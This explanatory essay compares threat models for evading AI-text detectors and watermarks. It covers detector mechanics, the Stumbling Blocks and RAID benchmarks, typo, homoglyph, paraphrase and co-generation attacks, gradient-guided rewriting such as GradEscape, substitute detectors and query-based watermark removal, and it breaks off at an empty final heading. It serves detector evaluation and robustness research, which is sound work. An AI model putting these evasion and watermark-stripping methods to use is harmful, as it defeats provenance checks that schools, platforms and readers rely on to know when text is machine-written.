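# Evading AI-text detectors with only prompt and sampling access to the generator: the threat model and what it can show

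## Text generators, detectors and what an attacker can reach

An AI-text detector scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a piece of text. Teachers run detectors on essays, and online platforms use them against spam, fake reviews and disinformation. Some people who use a generator, meaning a language model such as GPT or Claude, want to hide it. How well a detector works against them depends on what they can do, so researchers specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. In a common threat model, the attacker can prompt the generator, change its sampling settings and edit its output, but has no access to the detector. *Stumbling Blocks* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to stress-test eight detectors under twelve attacks.

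### How a generator picks words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. The softmax function then turns the logits l into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

The generator assigns a probability to each possible next token, draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", after which "grey" and "overcast" are likely and "sugary" is unlikely.

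Sampling settings let a user control how tokens are drawn from the model's distribution without changing the model itself. Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and a repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to come up again. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) treats all of these as functions that take the model's distribution and return an altered one.

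Anyone who can run a language model can compute the probability it assigns to each token of an existing text, given the tokens before it. Averaging the negative logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-perplexity, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. Human writing tends to score higher than machine writing. In Dugan, Hwang and colleagues' *RAID* (2024), a benchmark of over six million generated texts, human documents had a mean perplexity of 9.09 under LLaMA 7B, against 5.01 for GPT-4's output and 3.39 for ChatGPT's. But text from MPT, an open model without chat training, averaged 14.0.

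### Probability-based detectors

A probability-based detector, also called metric-based or zero-shot, scores how predictable a text is to a language model and needs no training examples. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes an early one, built as a visual aid. It colours each word by its rank in a model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. Two further views show each word's probability and how spread out the model's predictions were at that point. In the paper's test, human texts used words outside the top 100 about 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. Students judged 72% of texts correctly with the colours, up from 54% without. The paper states that the method assumes generators sample mostly from the likely end of the distribution, and an attacker with access to sampling settings can interfere with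 this assumption.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compare a text with slightly altered copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a later and cheaper variant, breaks the original procedure into three steps: perturb, score, compare. A second model blanks out short spans and fills them with alternatives, which yields many near-copies x̃ of the text x. The scoring model p then rates the original and all the copies, and the detector computes

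d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

Text sampled from p tends to sit near a local peak of p, so almost any rewording lowers its probability and d comes out large. Rewording a human sentence may raise or lower its probability. In their main test, Mitchell and colleagues masked two-word spans until 15% of the words were gone, and made 100 reworded copies of each article. Dividing d by the spread of the copies' scores improved detection slightly.

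A detector that relies on perplexity alone can mistake machine text for human writing when the prompt is unusual. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If a chatbot is asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, its answer will contain word combinations that look very surprising without the prompt, which the detector normally doesn't have. The paper's detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to a second, closely related model. The cross-perplexity estimates how much surprise the subject matter would cause regardless of who wrote the text, so a low ratio suggests a machine wrote it. The capybara passage, written by GPT-4, had a high perplexity but scored 0.73, below the cut-off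 of 0.901. On a range of documents, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000.

### Trained detectors and watermarks

A trained detector is a classifier fitted to labelled human and machine texts, usually by further training a small pretrained language model such as RoBERTa. It learns whatever features separated the two classes in its training data, such as favourite phrases, sentence shapes and layout. Its developers don't have to specify these features, and the features are hard to identify afterwards. The detector's accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on. Dugan and colleagues tested a large RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output, setting its threshold so that it flagged 5% of human texts. It caught 96.3% of GPT-2's texts but 33.8% of GPT-4's.

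Watermarks work differently, because the provider plants the signal. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a hash of the previous token seeds a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The generator adds a constant to the logits of the green tokens and samples as usual. Someone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists later, without the language model, and count. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, a person writing T tokens should hit green about γT times, so the test statistic is

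z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

One sample passage has 36 tokens. Chance would make 9 of them green, but 28 were. The probability of getting that many by luck is around 6 in 100 trillion.

Providers have since moved to watermarks that leave the model's word frequencies unchanged on average. One is Gumbel-max, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate token, and the generator picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Suppose "grey" has p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, while "overcast" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.9. Their values are 0.36 and about 0.77, so the generator picks "overcast". Averaged over all possible keys, it still picks each token with probability p. The detector recomputes r for each token in a text and adds up −log(1 − r). A token chosen without the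 key contributes 1 on average, while "overcast" here contributes 2.3.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method from the same family. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark needs a certain length of text and can carry little signal where only one word is correct, as in most code and many statements of fact. A missing watermark also doesn't show that a human wrote the text, since another company's model would have a different key or none.

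### What the attacker can reach

Papers often call attackers "white-box" or "black-box" according to whether they have access to a system's internals. These terms are ambiguous here because there are two systems, the generator and the detector. Two papers also use "white-box" to describe the detector's access to the generator, not the attacker's access to either. Mitchell and colleagues use it when the detector can obtain the generator's probabilities for a text, which they note does not require its weights. Wang and colleagues use it for detectors that have the generator's weights. It is clearer to grade the attacker's access to the generator and to the detector separately.

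| Access to the generator | What it lets the attacker do |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Give instructions and example texts |
| Sampling settings | Adjust temperature, top-p, penalties |
| Next-token scores | See the probabilities of likely next tokens |
| Decoding access | Change those scores, or step in between one token and the next |
| Fine-tuning | Train the generator further on chosen examples |
| Weights | Run, inspect and alter the model at will |

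These levels are not strictly cumulative, since a company may let customers fine-tune a hosted model and still hide its next-token scores. The second and third levels are also less widely available than they were. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, says that parameter support can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a request for a temperature of 0.1 returns an error saying that GPT-5 supports only the default value. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, shows a similar error for next-token scores, though one poster still got some from GPT-5.1. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. An attacker who insists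 on one of these models is left with only prompts and editing, while one who accepts an open-weight model can use every row of the table.

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the detector. Dugan and colleagues assume nearly the same, with an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and cannot test variants on it. The next level of access is a yes/no answer. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), a study of detectors that learn from only a few examples, assumes an attacker who sends each rewrite to the detector once and sees only the label. Scores are more useful to an attacker because they show whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. Some commercial detectors give scores to any customer; GPTZero, for example, rated the capybara passage 49.71% likely to be AI-generated.

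The highest level of access is to the detector's weights or, for a watermark, the key. With the weights, an attacker can also run a gradient-based attack, which uses a model's derivatives to find the change that most alters its output. For Binoculars, the upper levels of access are equivalent, because Hans and colleagues published the code and built it on the openly available Falcon models. Anyone who knows that a website uses Binoculars can run the same detector themselves.

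Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much each level of detector access helps an attacker remove a watermark. They generated answers of about 360 tokens and set the detector to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. With a single-key Gumbel-max watermark, paraphrasing the whole text removed the mark 70.4% of the time with no detector access, 81.4% with yes/no answers and 99.9% with token-level scores. When the attacker could change only a tenth of the words, the figures were 1.5%, 1.6% and 72.2%. The benefit of access therefore depends on how much of the text the attacker is willing to change. Yes/no answers mostly help the attacker know when to stop, which is why paraphrasing with them distorted the text slightly less than paraphrasing without detector access. They also found that a single overall p-value is nearly as useful as token-level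 scores, because the attacker can alter a token and see how the p-value changes.

Most people cannot use the watermark detectors that providers run. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes detection as a private preview for regulators, researchers, journalists and some other organisations, with wider access planned.

### Before, during and after generation

An attacker can act before, during or after generation, and each stage requires a different level of access to the generator. Before generation, the attacker can reword the request or add a sample of human prose to imitate. During generation, the attacker can change how tokens are drawn, through sampling settings if the provider offers them or through decoding access. Wang and colleagues tried two attacks that need decoding access, which is more than the prompts and settings their own threat model allows. These attacks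 insert a stray character or typo as the text is being produced and clean it up at the end, so each later token depends on a context that the reader and the detector never see. After generation, the attacker can misspell words, swap synonyms or pass the text through a paraphrasing model. Seven of the twelve attacks are of this kind, and they need no access to the generator.

Any of these can defeat a detector if the attacker does not care how the text reads afterwards. Gehrmann and colleagues noted in 2019 that a generator forced to draw unlikely words might fool their tool, but would also write less coherently and so might not fool a reader. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. At a temperature of 1.0, its texts had an average perplexity of 38, compared with 14 for human texts on the same prompts. At 1.3, the average was above 14,000 and the output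 was nonsense, so it matters little if a detector misses it.

A robustness test needs a perturbation budget, a measure of how far an attack changes a text or lowers its quality. A strong attack greatly reduces detection on a small budget. For typos and character swaps, Wang and colleagues use Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. "Grey" and "gray" are 1 apart. For paraphrases they use BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the text before and after using a language model's internal representations. Prompt attacks have no original text to compare with, so for these the researchers use perplexity and MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of machine texts resembles a collection of human ones. These measures have no common unit, so comparisons between different kinds of attack are looser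 than comparisons within a kind.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each text a score and labels it machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Values near 0, which also occur in this literature, mean that the detector almost always rates human texts as more machine-like than machine texts. Mitchell and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 for DetectGPT on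 news articles from the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind.

TPR at 1% FPR asks a narrower question: if the threshold may flag only 1% of human texts, what share of machine texts does the detector catch? This is closer to what a school needs to know, since a false accusation does more harm than a missed essay. The two measures can disagree badly. Take 100 human and 100 machine texts with these made-up scores:

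| Texts | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most | 95 | between 0.05 and 0.40 |
| Human, unusually formulaic | 5 | 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 |
| Machine, most | 90 | 0.70 |
| Machine, very typical | 10 | 0.99 |

Pairing each of the 100 machine texts with each of the 100 human texts gives 10,000 pairs. The ten machine texts at 0.99 score higher than all 100 human texts, which accounts for 1,000 pairs. The other 90 score higher than the 95 ordinary human texts and lower than the five formulaic ones, which adds 8,550. The machine text therefore scores higher in 9,550 of the 10,000 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.955, and most readers would call that a good detector.

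At 1% FPR, the detector may flag only one human text, so the threshold must be above 0.94. Only the ten machine texts that score 0.99 exceed it, so the TPR is 10%. If the detector may flag five human texts, the threshold can drop to 0.70, and the detector catches every machine text. An attack could rewrite only the ten machine texts at 0.99 and lower their scores to 0.70, like the rest. The AUROC would then fall only from 0.955 to 0.950, but the TPR at 1% FPR would fall from 10% to zero.

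A detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer machine texts at a low FPR. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on output from the same generator they tested it on, and it had an AUROC of 0.919 before any attack. It caught 99.6% of machine texts at 20% FPR but only 5.4% at 5% FPR, about what flagging texts at random would achieve. A detector trained on ChatGPT answers had a lower AUROC on the same test, 0.880, but caught 81.2% at 5% FPR.

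Hans and colleagues argue on these grounds that AUROC alone is inadequate, and report results at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Measuring a rate that low requires many human-written texts, since the smallest nonzero rate a sample of 100 can give is 1%. It also requires a detector that can reach such a low rate at some threshold. Dugan and colleagues found no threshold that brought the false positive rate of ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, below 16.9%.

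## The case for limiting the attacker to prompts and sampling settings

Wang and colleagues set out to test detectors "under realistic scenarios", and they give their attacker the same access to the generator that a customer would have. When they wrote, in early 2024, most of the best language models were closed. Customers of GPT-4 or Claude could enter prompts in a chat window or through a programming interface, and could change some sampling settings. The attacker has no access to the detector and no knowledge of it.

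They also leave out adversarial attacks, which search for the changes that most mislead a particular classifier. Their stated reason is again that the best generators are closed. That reason is disputable, because an adversarial attack exploits the detector, not the generator. Later in the paper they give a more fitting reason, that attackers in practice do not know in detail which detector they face, and use it to distinguish their work from earlier adversarial studies. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, had used adversarial word substitution and adversarial prompts to deceive an OpenAI classifier, DetectGPT and a watermark.

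Dugan and colleagues test detectors in RAID against an adversary who has exactly one query and no knowledge of the detector. They therefore choose eleven attacks that need no feedback and leave out gradient-based methods. All eleven alter finished text, with changes ranging from British spellings, deleted articles and extra spaces to a paraphrase of the whole passage.

### Reasons for the limit

The limits fit many of the people whom schools and platforms hope to catch. A student with a generated essay can reword the prompt, change sentences by hand or paste the essay into a paraphrasing tool. The student probably doesn't know which detector the school uses and submits the essay only once, which corresponds to RAID's single query. Wang and colleagues also imitate ordinary behaviour in places. The typos they introduce follow the error rates in a study of real keystrokes, so 55.6% are wrong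 letters and only 1.1% are letters in the wrong order. But they infer the attacker's limits from what providers offer, not from watching people evade detectors, and some newer closed models no longer let users set the temperature.

Such attacks can also take little computing. Changing a few letters requires no language model, and all the experiments in Wang and colleagues' study used about 500 GPU hours. In their February 2024 preprint, they call non-adversarial attacks "less costly" than adversarial ones, but they dropped the phrase from the version published later that year at ACL, a language-processing conference. The claim was too broad because both studies also use Dipper, a paraphrasing model that has 11 billion parameters in the version RAID uses. Running Dipper takes more computing than sending a text to a detector's website and reading the label.

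For a benchmark, the best reason for this limit is that researchers can make the attacked texts once and compare every detector on them. An attacker who never sees a detector's output produces the same text whichever detector is run on it. RAID contains 509,014 generated texts and 14,971 human ones, each in one clean and eleven attacked versions, for a total of 6,287,820. Generation took 14,872 GPU hours, and anyone who builds a detector can now reuse the texts.

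An attacker who adapts to the detector needs a new set of texts for each detector. Trying 100 variants of every generated text in RAID's clean set would take about 51 million queries per detector, and commercial detectors typically charge by the token. Gradient-based attacks would also reduce the number of detectors that could be tested, because four of RAID's twelve are commercial products whose makers don't release the models, so outsiders cannot compute the gradients.

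Dugan and colleagues built a public leaderboard on this basis. Developers run their detector on a tenth of the data, whose labels are hidden, and submit the outputs. The leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately. In Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Dugan credits leaderboards with much of the success of fields such as computer vision, and says that Originality.ai, which sells a detector, got in touch soon after the data came out.

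Developers can tune their detectors to a fixed set of texts. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a three-month competition on RAID in which nine teams submitted 23 detectors. Several teams passed 99% accuracy on machine text, but they had trained on the same domains and generators that the test used, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on an unfamiliar generator. In 2024, Dugan and colleagues had predicted that developers would specialise in whatever the benchmark covers, even without training on its examples, until reported accuracy was too high again.

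A weak attacker is also enough to show that a detector fails. If typos defeat a detector, attackers with more access can defeat it too, because they can also insert typos. But a detector that withstands the limited attacker may still fail against one with more access. Wang and colleagues mostly report failures, since almost none of the detectors they tested withstood every attack.

Not knowing the detector puts an attacker at a disadvantage, because different attacks defeat different detectors. In RAID, at a 5% false positive rate, swapping words for synonyms lowered Binoculars' detection rate by 36.1 points but raised that of OpenAI's large GPT-2 detector by 22.7 points. An attacker who picks a method blindly may therefore make the text easier to detect. Dugan and colleagues conclude that attacking an arbitrary detector without prior knowledge will be difficult, but add that attackers may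 respond by working out what a detector was trained on or by querying it repeatedly.

### Eight detectors and twelve attacks

Wang and colleagues give a generator the first 20 tokens of a human-written news article and let it continue, which produces texts of a little over 100 tokens. They test on 1,000 texts, half human and half machine, and use another 8,000 for training. Their main results use GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and they also report results for LLaMA-2 and GPT-4.

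Four of the eight detectors are probability-based. A reduced form of GLTR averages the probabilities of a text's tokens, Rank and LogRank average each token's position in the model's list of predictions, and the fourth is DetectGPT. Three others are trained detectors, namely OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, a ChatGPT detector called SimpleAI, and a classifier that the researchers built from DeBERTa, a small pretrained model, using text from the generator under test. The eighth is the green-list watermark.

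They sort the twelve attacks into four families.

| Family | Attacks | Access to the generator | Several strengths tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Typos; look-alike characters; invisible formatting characters | None | Yes |
| Paraphrasing | Synonyms; short spans; single sentences; the whole text | None | Yes |
| Prompting | Reworded prompt; example texts; letter substitution | Prompts | No |
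| Co-generating | Emoji or typos added during generation and removed afterwards | Decoding access | Yes |

Editing attacks keep the wording and change at most one character in a word. For example, they might replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same to a reader but is a different symbol to a computer. Paraphrasing attacks range from replacing chosen words with synonyms, supplied by a dictionary or a language model, to rewriting the whole passage at once. Dipper does the latter and may reorder, split or merge sentences.

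In one prompting attack, a paraphrasing model rewords the request. In another, the attacker gives the generator a human-written text to imitate and a machine-generated text to avoid imitating. In the letter-substitution attack, the attacker tells the generator to swap certain letters throughout its output, then swaps them back afterward. Only GPT-4 wrote acceptable text under this instruction, so the researchers report the letter-substitution attack for GPT-4 alone.

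### Where the tests depart from the scope

The scope lets the attacker change the generator's prompt and sampling settings, but none of the twelve attacks changes the sampling settings. The researchers chose one temperature for each generator, 1.5 for GPT-J and 0.7 for GPT-4, to keep the text from repeating itself, and used top-p sampling at 0.96. They list sampling attacks as future work, alongside fine-tuning the generator and editing by hand. They also cite evidence that trained detectors generally do worse on sampling strategies they did not see in training.

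RAID tests some of these sampling settings. It generates each text twice with each model, once by always taking the most likely token and once by sampling at random from the full distribution. For open models, it repeats both with a repetition penalty. Closed models offer slightly different penalties, which RAID leaves out, so it has no penalised text from the models that motivated the limited attacker. Dugan and colleagues treat the settings as conditions of generation rather than attacks, but the distinction makes no difference for a user who changes a setting to avoid detection.

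The co-generating attacks have the opposite problem, since they need decoding access, which is outside the scope. Wang and colleagues concede in an appendix that these attacks are not yet widely available because they require a white-box generator. An attacker confined to GPT-4 or Claude could not have used them. Wang and colleagues still include both attacks in their average, and probability-based detectors did worse against this family than against any other.

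The nearest equivalent that needs only prompt and sampling access is the letter-substitution prompt, but the researchers could not control its strength, and it damaged the text more than their other attacks did. They point to typo co-generation as the milder version with adjustable strength, but it needs decoding access.

This conflicts with another part of the scope, which is to apply every attack at several strengths, because each prompting attack has only one. Prompts are usually too short to reword gradually, and adding more examples had no clear effect on the measures of text quality. The results therefore show how quickly a detector fails as typos accumulate, but not how it responds to a gradually stronger prompt.

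The largest mismatch concerns the detectors. Wang and colleagues run the probability-based detectors with the weights of the model that wrote the texts, so GPT-J scores GPT-J's output. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4, so for its texts the researchers compared twelve open models as substitutes and chose the smallest GPT-2, which worked best. The table shows results for five detectors before any attack, with the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate.

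| Detector | AUROC, GPT-J text | Caught, GPT-J text | AUROC, GPT-4 text | Caught, GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogRank | 0.874 | 50.0% | 0.660 | 5.0% |
| DetectGPT (10 copies, normalised) | 0.852 | 30.8% | 0.595 | 5.8% |
| OpenAI detector, large | 0.886 | 53.6% | 0.577 | 6.0% |
| SimpleAI | 0.880 | 81.2% | 0.868 | 81.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.919 | 5.4% | 1.000 | 99.8% |

LogRank and DetectGPT do about as well as chance on GPT-4's texts, so an attacker using GPT-4 would hardly need to evade them. The attacker is limited to prompts and sampling settings because some generators are closed, yet the main results come from an open generator whose weights are available to the probability-based detectors. That setup fits a company looking for its own model's output, but a school or a website would be closer to the GPT-4 case.

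Dugan and colleagues instead run each probability-based detector with its default scoring model, to match the most realistic use, and none of these models wrote any of the texts. The two studies therefore assume nearly the same attacker but different defenders. If a detector scores differently in the two, part of the gap may come from the defender's knowledge of the generator rather than from the attacks.

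RAID's assumption means only that the attacker doesn't know which detector will check the text. The attacker may still know how detectors work in general, and some of RAID's attacks rely on this. The misspelling attack ranks candidate words by their likelihood under a small GPT-2 model and misspells the most likely ones, because the researchers expect those errors to be the most effective. Another attack uses Dipper, a paraphraser built to evade detectors.

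### Extending a stated scope

One defense of limiting the attacker is that the scope is stated, so readers know what the tests cover and other researchers can add to it. Wang and colleagues make a version of this argument in discussing their limitations, where they present the study as a reproducible procedure that others can apply to more generators and detectors. They also released their code and data. The ACL version states the same scope as the preprint.

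The reply works for most of the mismatches. Testing sampling attacks requires another batch of texts from the same generators with different settings, much as RAID has. Anyone who wants a ranking for closed models can leave out the two co-generating attacks and average the rest. The probability-based detectors can run with substitute scoring models throughout, as they already do for GPT-4. In each case, researchers still generate the texts, alter them and then score them.

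An attacker who learns from the detector needs its scores or labels before the text is final, so each detector faces texts made for it alone. Researchers would then lose the shared set of texts, which is the main reason the limited attacker is useful for comparing detectors.

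## The case for assuming an attacker who adapts to the detector

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, and they build an attack for that particular defence. For AI-text detectors, this means testing against an adaptive attacker, who uses knowledge of the detector, or its answers, to shape the text. People who hold this view accept that detectors will no longer be tested on a shared set of texts, because texts written without knowledge of a detector cannot show how it will perform once people try to evade it.

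### A rule from cryptography

Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key. Shannon admitted that a codebreaker often doesn't know which system the sender used. But he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since anyone who relies on a system must expect others to find out how it works. Cryptographers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it in 1883.

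Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They argue that a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and outsiders cannot extract it by querying the system. A watermark key comes close to meeting both conditions, although text already in circulation carries the old key's mark. A trained detector's weights fit the conditions less well, because replacing them means training again and outsiders can approximate them by sending texts and recording the outputs. Binoculars is wholly public, so it has no secret.

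The principle took hold in machine learning after many defences had failed. Most were meant to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten methods for detecting such images against three attackers: one who doesn't know a detector is in place, one who knows the detector's design and training method but has no copy of it, and one who has its parameters. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits from the unaware attacker. When Carlini and Wagner targeted that detector directly, every attempt succeeded, and the average size of the alteration rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. All ten detectors failed against the attacker who had the parameters.

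Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. They examined nine defences from one conference. Seven appeared robust because they hid the gradient that an attacker would follow, but images that fooled them still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

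By 2020, most people who proposed a defence against adversarial examples also tried adaptive attacks on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen such defences they chose. No single attack would have worked on all of them, so they concluded that this kind of test can't be automated. This is a problem for a benchmark of AI-text detectors, because each detector's result would depend partly on how hard and how skilfully someone had tried to beat it.

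The rule has since spread to language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. It uses attacks that ignore the defence only as a baseline, and adds attacks designed against each defence so that its evaluation doesn't rely on the defence being secret.

### Whose gradient an attack needs

A closed generator, which is Wang and colleagues' reason for leaving out adversarial attacks, blocks only some of them. Suppose a prompt p goes into a generator, which writes a text x, and a detector gives the text a score s. If text were continuous, the chain rule would give

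ds/dp = (ds/dx) · (dx/dp)

The detector's factor, ds/dx, describes how the score responds to changes in the text, and the generator's factor, dx/dp, describes how the text responds to changes in the prompt. An attacker who edits a finished essay needs only ds/dx, whichever model or person wrote the essay.

An attacker who uses gradients to search for a better prompt needs them from both the detector and the generator, so a closed generator blocks that attack. Training the generator to write less detectable text also requires more than prompt and sampling access. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model have some of the additional access needed. They can choose the training examples but cannot pass a detector's gradient back into the weights.

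In the grid below, "open" means the attacker has the system's weights, and "closed" means the attacker can at most use it through a website or programming interface.

| | Open detector | Closed detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Open generator** | Edit finished text with the detector's gradient; search for prompts by gradient; train the generator to lower the score | Do the same with a substitute detector's gradient, or use the real detector's answers as a guide |
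| **Closed generator** | Edit finished text with the detector's gradient; train a separate rewriting model | Edit text, or train a rewriting model, with a substitute detector's gradient or the real detector's answers |

The limited attacker and the attacker in *Fight Poison with Poison* both belong in the bottom right cell, but only the second sees the detector's output. The second attacker may write and rewrite text with commercial models, and uses the labelled rewrites to produce better ones.

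A detector can be public even when the generator is closed. Two of the detectors Wang and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and SimpleAI, are public downloads. Someone who writes with GPT-4, a closed generator, and wants to evade either one can compute that detector's exact gradient.

### How an attacker uses gradients on text

Gradients are more useful for attacking images than text, because an attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount. A detector turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attacker can compute how changing those numbers would affect the score. But a small change to an embedding usually produces one that doesn't correspond to any word.

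One solution is to use the gradient only to decide which words to change. Zhou, He and Sun (2024), in *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*, rank a text's words by combining the size of the detector's gradient at each word with the change in the text's perplexity when that word is removed. They blank out the highest-ranked words in turn, generate replacements with a small language model and test these against the detector. A replacement must be the same part of speech, the surrounding passage must keep a similar meaning, and the attack may change at most 40% of the words.

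They tried this on the SimpleAI detector with its own question-and-answer data. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.511, and it caught only 2.7% of the machine texts. Eight comparison methods, including synonym swaps, translation into German and back, and paraphrasing with Dipper, left the AUROC at 0.958 or higher. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SimpleAI kept about 96% of its original AUROC on average across their attacks, more than any other detector except the watermark. The two studies used different texts, but in both, the ordinary attacks alone would have made this detector look fairly safe.

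Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GradEscape*, instead train a rewriting model against the detector. A rewriter normally picks one word at each position, and this choice breaks the chain of derivatives. During training, they skip the choice and feed the detector a weighted average of embeddings. If the rewriter gives "grey" a probability of 0.7 and "overcast" 0.3, the detector receives

0.7 × embedding("grey") + 0.3 × embedding("overcast")

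A small shift in these probabilities now produces a small shift in the detector's score, so the gradient can flow back into the rewriter. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α · L_wording + β · L_meaning + (1 − α − β) · L_detector

L_detector is large when the detector classifies the output as machine-written. L_wording and L_meaning are large when the output strays from the original's wording or meaning, so α and β act as a perturbation budget. The weighted average makes sense only if the rewriter and the detector divide text into the same tokens. When no suitable rewriter exists, the researchers build one from the detector's base model, training it first to copy text and then to evade detection. The rewriter has 139 million parameters and evades detectors more often than the 11-billion-parameter Dipper in most of their comparisons. Once trained, it no longer needs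 access to the detector.

### When the detector is closed

An attacker who cannot compute a detector's gradient can estimate something similar by changing one word at a time and watching the score. This takes many queries. Meng and colleagues found that TextFooler, an existing attack of this kind, needed 500 to 700 per text, which they consider impractical. The attack is even harder when the detector returns only a label instead of a score.

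An attacker can avoid making new queries to the detector for every text by training a substitute. The attacker sends a collection of texts to the real detector, records its labels and trains a classifier to imitate them. The attacker has this classifier's weights and so can use its gradient. Meng and colleagues do this with as few as 2,000 queries, which TextFooler would use up on three or four texts. They can also identify the detector's base model, because different models split unusual strings into different tokens, which affects the detector's scores.

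Zhou and colleagues used a substitute model to attack CheckGPT, a trained detector. CheckGPT's weights are public, but the researchers treated it as closed and trained the substitute on its predictions for 720,000 texts, far more than most attackers could send to a commercial detector. CheckGPT still caught 54% of the machine texts after their attack, compared with at least 76% after any of the eight comparison methods.

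### What carries over to stronger attackers

Failures against the limited attacker carry over to stronger attackers and successes don't, because extra access only adds to the attacks available. Let r(a) be the share of machine texts that a detector catches after attack a, at a fixed threshold. If every attack in a set A also belongs to a larger set B, then

min over B of r(a) ≤ min over A of r(a)

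Suppose a detector catches 70% of texts with typos and 40% of paraphrased texts, so its worst result is 40%. If the attacker can also use the detector's gradient, and the detector catches 5% of the texts from that attack, the worst result falls to 5%. If it catches 85% of them, the worst result stays at 40%, because the attacker can still paraphrase.

Carlini and Wagner use this reasoning to decide which tests to run. If a detector fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it, they see no need for further tests. If it withstands an attacker who has its parameters, an attacker without them should fail too. They test an attacker who knows about the detector but lacks its parameters only when the unaware attacker fails and the one with the parameters succeeds.

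The inequality holds only if both sides use the same detector, texts, threshold and perturbation budget. If the larger set allows the attacker to change only a tenth of the words, it doesn't include a paraphrase that rewrites every sentence. The inequality also applies to the minimum but not the average. In the example above, the average over typos and paraphrasing is 55%, and adding the gradient attack that the detector withstands raises it to 65%. Wang and colleagues rank detectors by their average over attacks, so adding attacks could make a detector look more robust.

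Access to the detector also helps an attacker who has no new way to edit text. Suppose typos get only the first of two texts past the detector, and paraphrasing gets only the second past it. Each attack alone leaves a detection rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both on each text and keep whichever works brings the rate down to zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring defences by the best attack for each input. An attacker without detector access cannot make that choice, or even know which attack works better on average. Reaching the lowest detection rate published for attacks made without detector access would therefore take some luck, or knowledge that this attacker doesn't have.

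Nobody can test every attack in B. A gradient-based attack may fail because the detector is robust or because the researcher set the attack up badly, so the lowest detection rate measured is only an upper limit on the worst-case rate. Athalye and colleagues suggest that if attacks that ignore the gradient do better than attacks that follow it, the gradient attack is probably broken.

### Replies from the other side

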